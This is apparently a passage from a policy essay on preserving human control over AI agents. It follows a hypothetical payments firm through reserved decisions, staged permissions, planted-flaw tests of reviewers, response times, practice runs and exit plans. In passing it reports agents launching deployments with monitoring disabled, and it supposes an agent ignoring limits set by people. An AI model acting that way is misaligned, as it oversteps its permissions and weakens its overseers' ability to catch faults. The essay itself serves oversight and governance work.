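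Evaluators may also have other business with the company they assess, such as selling it testing tools or consulting, which they could lose by writing a harsh report. The usual cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

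The counterargument is that few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them learned how by working for developers. A strict ban could leave the job to people who are independent but can't do it well. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it still depends on them for access.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer pay its auditor but not hire one if either has a financial interest in the other. That clearly excludes an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but less clearly one with a large consulting contract, and AVERI had asked for some of the auditing provisions to be clearer. The bill would also require an annual report to Congress on whether the organisations that verify the largest developers remain independent of the industry. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter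 to the secretary of commerce. A verifier could therefore start a process that ends in a compulsory halt, which an auditor under the accord could not.

### When required oversight is only a signature

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The requirement can then make things worse by legitimising a flawed system, since a person appears to be in charge, and by shifting the blame to that person when something goes wrong. The head of operations at the payments firm, who still signs every release in month 24, is in much the same position.

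The EU's rules partly address Green's criticism. Under Article 14, overseers must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and Article 26 requires them to have competence as well as authority. But neither article requires a firm to show that its overseers catch faults, evidence Green would demand before an agency adopts an algorithm. His criticism also applies more to approving individual decisions than to stopping a system. An engineer who halts all payouts because refunds have tripled in an hour doesn't need to judge each refund.

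Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further, suggesting that more regulation may leave companies with less real control over their AI. As rules multiply, a company spreads responsibility across compliance, legal, security and risk teams, and sets up committees that look impressive but can't veto anything. It may also come to depend more on vendors whose systems it can't inspect. Eventually, nobody may feel able to act. Frimpong presents this as a conjecture, without data, and doesn't claim that it happens in every organisation.

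The pattern he describes may also have another explanation. Complex AI could make systems harder to control and also prompt more regulation, in which case companies with more rules would have less control even if the rules helped. Knight Capital, for example, was already subject to a rule requiring automatic limits on trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later penalised it for breaking that rule. The rule didn't give Knight control, but nothing suggests that it took any away, and proper compliance would probably have prevented most of the loss.

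More overseers may help or hinder, depending on how a company combines their powers. Suppose the payments firm gives four people a say in stopping the agent, and each has an independent 80% chance of being reachable and willing to act within seven minutes. The firm stops the agent in time in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴) if all four must agree, but in 99.8% if any one of them can stop it, even though its compliance file would list the same four names under both rules.

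If any one of them can halt the agent, some halts will be needless, because each can be wrong. If each stops the agent needlessly in one week out of a hundred, the firm will have about two needless halts a year. At $4 million each, these would cost $8 million a year, and the firm may well decide to require agreement after all. If it had kept enough fallback capacity to make a halt cost $0.5 million, needless halts would cost $1 million a year, and it could let the night-shift engineer stop the agent without phoning anyone.

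## Ways to keep the handover reversible

If the night-shift engineer halts the payments firm's agent, somebody has to decide the next morning whether to switch it back on. The agent may have the fullest account of what went wrong, so the firm could easily end up following the agent's advice on whether to restart it. To keep real authority over decisions like this one, the firm has to choose in advance which ones to keep for itself.

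### Decisions reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues call decisions that should stay with humans "non-delegable". Their examples for AI developers include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. They point out that Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choices such as which experiment to run next, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Any list of non-delegable decisions should include that one, because a mistake in monitoring can hide later mistakes.

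The payments firm could reserve these decisions:

- raising one of the agent's limits or giving it a new permission
- muting, changing or deleting a monitor
- changing the model behind the agent, or the model that reviews its work
- approving any release that affects the payout file or the stop command
- restarting the agent after a halt
- retiring a manual procedure, or cutting the last post of someone who can carry it out
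- telling the regulator about an incident

A short list needs no extra review time. Suppose three of the sixty weekly releases affect the payout file or the stop command. Reviewing those three properly takes six of the twelve hours the engineers already spend on review. The other six hours cover three of the remaining 57 releases. The chance that a person understands a release rises from 10% to 100% for the three most dangerous ones and falls to about 5% for the rest.

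Approval can still become a formality, as Anthropic's trial with the 61 analysts suggests. The firm could check for this by planting flawed proposals, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest. Planting one a month gives only a rough estimate of how often the head of operations catches them. If she rejects nine of the twelve planted in a year, her true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. But if she approves all twelve, she is almost certainly not reading them carefully.

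The agent might also ignore the list. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. The payments firm should therefore remove the relevant permissions from the harness rather than rely only on instructions.

### Authority in stages

An agent's permissions tend to grow because people request increases but nobody requests reductions. With staged authority, the firm starts the agent on a low limit, raises it after a good record, and writes down in advance what would make the firm lower it again. The firm can set fair criteria more easily before anyone has promised investors the savings from using the agent.

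| Refund limit | Condition for granting it | Condition for going back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | No wrong decisions on 300 past claims | More than 3 wrong in a weekly sample of 100 |
| $500 | Three months at $50 without a reduction | The same, or two weeks without a sample |
| $2,000 | Six months at $500, and clerks have shown they can still decide such claims | The same, or a wrong refund above $500 that nobody caught before the payout |

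A clerk decides the sampled claims without seeing the agent's answers, to avoid anchoring. At six minutes a claim, this takes ten hours a week. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, chance alone will trigger a reduction in its limit about once a year. If its error rate rises to 5%, the chance of a reduction is 74% in the first week and 93% within two. The reduction should take effect without a meeting, so that people have to argue for restoring the limit rather than for lowering it.

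For releases, the firm could use the indicators that Carlucci and colleagues want auditors to see, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention, the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. For example, the agent might lose the right to release at night if more than five exceptions are over 90 days old. A new model also makes the old record unreliable, so the firm should rerun the 300 claims before accepting an update.

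The best evidence that granting control in stages works comes from driver licensing, where many places give new drivers privileges, such as driving at night, step by step. A 2011 Cochrane review by Kelly Russell and colleagues found that such schemes typically cut crash rates among 16-year-olds by about 15% in the first year. Some of that reduction probably came from less driving, and the comparison with AI is imperfect because a model, unlike a car, can change overnight.

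Staged authority stops working if managers loosen a criterion whenever it is about to apply. The firm can make this harder by putting changes to the criteria on its list of reserved decisions and assigning those changes to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the agent.

### Planted flaws

A planted flaw is a deliberate mistake, such as a release that rounds refunds in the wrong direction. The firm hides it among real work to see whether anyone catches it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people.

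Suppose the firm plants 100 flaws in a year. The monitors catch 80 and people catch 5 of the other 20, so 15% get through. A year later, better monitors catch 95 and people catch none of the other 5, so 5% get through. The firm is safer overall, but its people no longer catch anything the monitors miss. It should therefore report separately the share of all flaws that get through and the share of the monitors' misses that people catch.

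Apollo has run tests like this on the AI systems that review agents' actions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those systems. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step.

Other industries have tested people this way for decades. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. US clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents only the tester knows, and face sanctions if they fail.

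Planted flaws may also improve attention by making flaws less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

The main difficulty with planted-flaw tests is that people behave differently when they suspect a test. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent samples disguised as patients' to 13 laboratories and concluded that laboratories take more care with samples they know are tests. Similarly, ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, even though the screeners regularly saw projected images of threats. Pistillo and colleagues accept that planted-flaw tests probably overstate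 how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, and the same may be true of AI reviewers, so a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one.

A firm can also choose planted flaws that are too easy to catch, or have the agent write them, in which case they may leave out the kinds of error the agent itself misses. Writing a hundred good flaws might take 300 hours a year. Someone has to keep a secret list of them and make sure none reaches a customer.

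### Timing the response

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how long a company takes to deal with a problem by adding the delays from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to repair. They infer from public documents that OpenAI expects staff to dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes. OpenAI took about five times that long in the September incident. Anthropic says that people almost always review a selected transcript within a week, which is soon enough to learn how an agent tends to behave but not to stop a bad release.

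Measuring how long flags take to resolve takes little extra work, since the firm's systems already record most of the times. But a single average can hide slow cases. If the firm resolves 18 flags in ten minutes each and two in five hours each, the median is ten minutes and the mean is 39, and neither shows that two faults ran for five hours. Staff can also improve the figure by closing flags without fixing the faults. The firm could let an AI system close flags too, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the flags closed by AI separately.

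A fault that no monitor flags has no recorded response time, so a firm with poor monitors can still appear to respond quickly. Planted flaws also help here, because the firm knows when each one began and can count the ones nobody found.

### Practice runs and a second supplier

In a practice run, the firm switches off the agent for a day and staff do the most urgent work by hand. This guards against the loss of skill described earlier and shows who depends on the agent without having told anyone. Four practice days a year take 640 hours for the 20-person team and delay releases.

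As a partial precedent, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator had more trouble with the thinking than with the controls, so a practice run without the AI agent should have staff diagnose a fault as well as type the release commands. Staff will learn little if the firm announces the run weeks ahead, picks the quietest day of the year and lets them ask the agent questions. The first run should cover only one function, though, because a failed run can harm real customers.

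A second supplier protects the firm if its vendor fails, raises prices or withdraws the agent. The firm might send 5% of refunds to another vendor's agent all year, which keeps the connection working and lets the firm compare the two agents' results. Keeping two sets of instructions tuned might cost $120,000 a year. The second contract is a formality if the firm sends no work through it.

A second vendor helps less if both vendors depend on the same cloud provider or model. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the causes are independent, both fail in 1% of years. If a shared cause accounts for two of those ten percentage points, both fail in more than 2% of years. Still, the switches away from Claude in 2026 are some evidence that having an alternative ready speeds up replacement.

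### Exit plans that somebody has tested

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, payment firms and many other financial firms to plan for leaving technology suppliers whose services support critical or important functions. Under Article 28, a firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. Exit plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically", according to the text reproduced by Unified Compliance, a compliance company. The firm must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another provider or back in-house.

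If the payments firm were in the EU, an agent rented from a vendor would probably count as such a service. An agent that the firm built and ran itself would fall outside Article 28, although its staff could depend on it just as much. A firm might also meet the requirement by planning a move to another vendor, without anyone learning to do the work by hand.

Supervisors have said little in public about whether these exit plans would work, but they have found weaknesses in related areas. Tuominen (2026), writing for the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks*, reports that some banks lag behind in renegotiating supplier contracts and planning for business continuity. Cloud services grew from about 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025. The ECB (2025) reports that it has required some banks to correct weaknesses in their IT continuity. It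 is also examining how well banks are prepared for cloud disruptions, according to the consultancy Management Solutions.

Leaving a supplier is risky even with a plan. Tuominen writes that changes to IT were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents banks reported in 2025, and an exit is a very large change. The British bank TSB spent years preparing to leave the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. When it moved in April 2018, the new platform failed immediately, many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and normal service did not return until December.

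RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* describes how an exit plan becomes a formality. It repeats a claim by the compliance vendor Copla that most financial firms think a contractual right to terminate is enough, even though they might be unable to manage without the service. *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*, from the consultancy Capco, says that early work on DORA produced mostly documents, and that a letter from the ECB now shifts attention to whether the measures work under pressure. Copla and Capco both sell help with the problem they describe, but Tuominen's remarks about continuity planning support the same view.

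The payments firm could write its plan and rehearse part of it each year in about 400 hours. One year it might move refunds to the second supplier for a week, and the next year back to its clerks.

### What a company could measure now

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for AI developers in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. They distinguish this gap from the capacity for oversight, because a company may have enough reviewers but give them other work. Pistillo and colleagues propose seven measures and want CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, to turn them into a common reporting standard.

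| Measure | Proposed by | Could a company compute it now? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of what agents may do, and with whose approval | Chan and colleagues | Yes | Easy exceptions, or approval without reading |
| Survey of AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Chan and colleagues | Yes, once it has listed the decisions | Staff understate AI's part |
| Computing as a share of R&D spending | Chan and colleagues | Yes, from its accounts | Prices change |
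| Time from action to repair | Pistillo and colleagues | Yes, mostly from existing records | Flags closed without a repair |
| Automation level of each task | Pistillo and colleagues | Yes; Anthropic publishes totals | A lenient rater, or an average that hides fully automated work |
| Computing that agents can use without approval | Pistillo and colleagues | Probably | Small limits for many agents that cooperate |
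| Share of planted flaws that nobody catches | Pistillo and colleagues | After building a test | Easy flaws, or reviewers who expect them |
| Defects in AI output, by type of human review | Chan and colleagues | With considerable effort | Defects that nobody finds don't count |

The payments firm could adapt most of these. If its agent costs $0.5 million a year and everything else in operations costs $2.5 million, the agent's share is 17%. If the vendor doubles its price, the share rises to 29% even though the agent does no more work.

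Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag behind events, so the chance to intervene may have shrunk by the time the numbers look bad. Handing over the last human task could also speed up the whole process while barely changing the metrics. They add that companies might understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention, and they suggest independent checks.

Those checks need secure access. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but the check was dropped from the assessment midway. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summary figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, since details of monitoring gaps would help an attacker.

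### Rivals that skip the safeguards

One objection is that every safeguard slows the firm down, so a rival without them will win its customers. All the measures described here would cost the payments firm about $328,000 a year, assuming staff time costs $100 an hour. That is 16% of the $2 million it told investors it would save, and a rival could use the same money to cut prices.

If the measures reduce the cost of a forced stop by $2 million, they pay for themselves when the firm expects such a stop more often than about once in six years. At the 20% yearly chance the engineer estimated in her memo, they save an average of $400,000 a year. But a rival that skipped the measures would still have a 33% chance of going five years without a stop, and it would look better managed during those years.

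Most of the measures cost money but don't delay work. Timing reviewers' responses and planting flaws for them to find don't slow the agent. Practice runs take four of about 260 working days a year, and reserving decisions for people delays three releases in sixty. The objection about delay is stronger for AI developers, because even a short delay could lose them a lasting lead. They could still test their reviewers without slowing their agents, but they would have more reason to resist practice runs. A law that applies to every competitor removes much of the disadvantage, as DORA does for exit plans within the EU.

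### A plan for the payments firm

This plan ranks the measures by how early the firm must start them, then by cost. The months are those of the original handover.

| Order | Measure | Yearly cost | Start by | If the firm starts in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserved decisions | $12,000 | Month 6, before the agent first acts alone | It has to take back decisions the agent already makes |
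| 2 | Staged limits and weekly samples | $52,000 | Month 6 | Managers who depend on the agent write the criteria |
| 3 | Exit plan and yearly rehearsal | $40,000 | Month 12, before links between functions multiply | It has to find the links first |
| 4 | Practice runs | $64,000 | Month 12, while every engineer can still make a release | It has to retrain people first |
| 5 | Second supplier | $120,000 | Month 12, before the instructions grow long | It has to separate policy from fixes for one model |
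| 6 | Response times | $10,000 | Month 15, before another model starts reviewing releases | Little lost except an early baseline |
| 7 | Planted flaws | $30,000 | Month 15 | It can't tell whether its reviewers have got worse |

If the firm can't afford every measure, it should drop the second supplier first. That measure costs the most and mainly helps with replacing the agent, which is usually the easier problem. The other six measures cost $208,000 a year in total. They don't provide the full fallback capacity discussed earlier, which costs $1 million a year, but they would help the firm find out whether it needs that capacity.

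If the firm has done none of this by month 24, it should still write the list of reserved decisions first, because that takes only a few days. It should then prepare a practice run for releases before it loses more of the people who used to make them.
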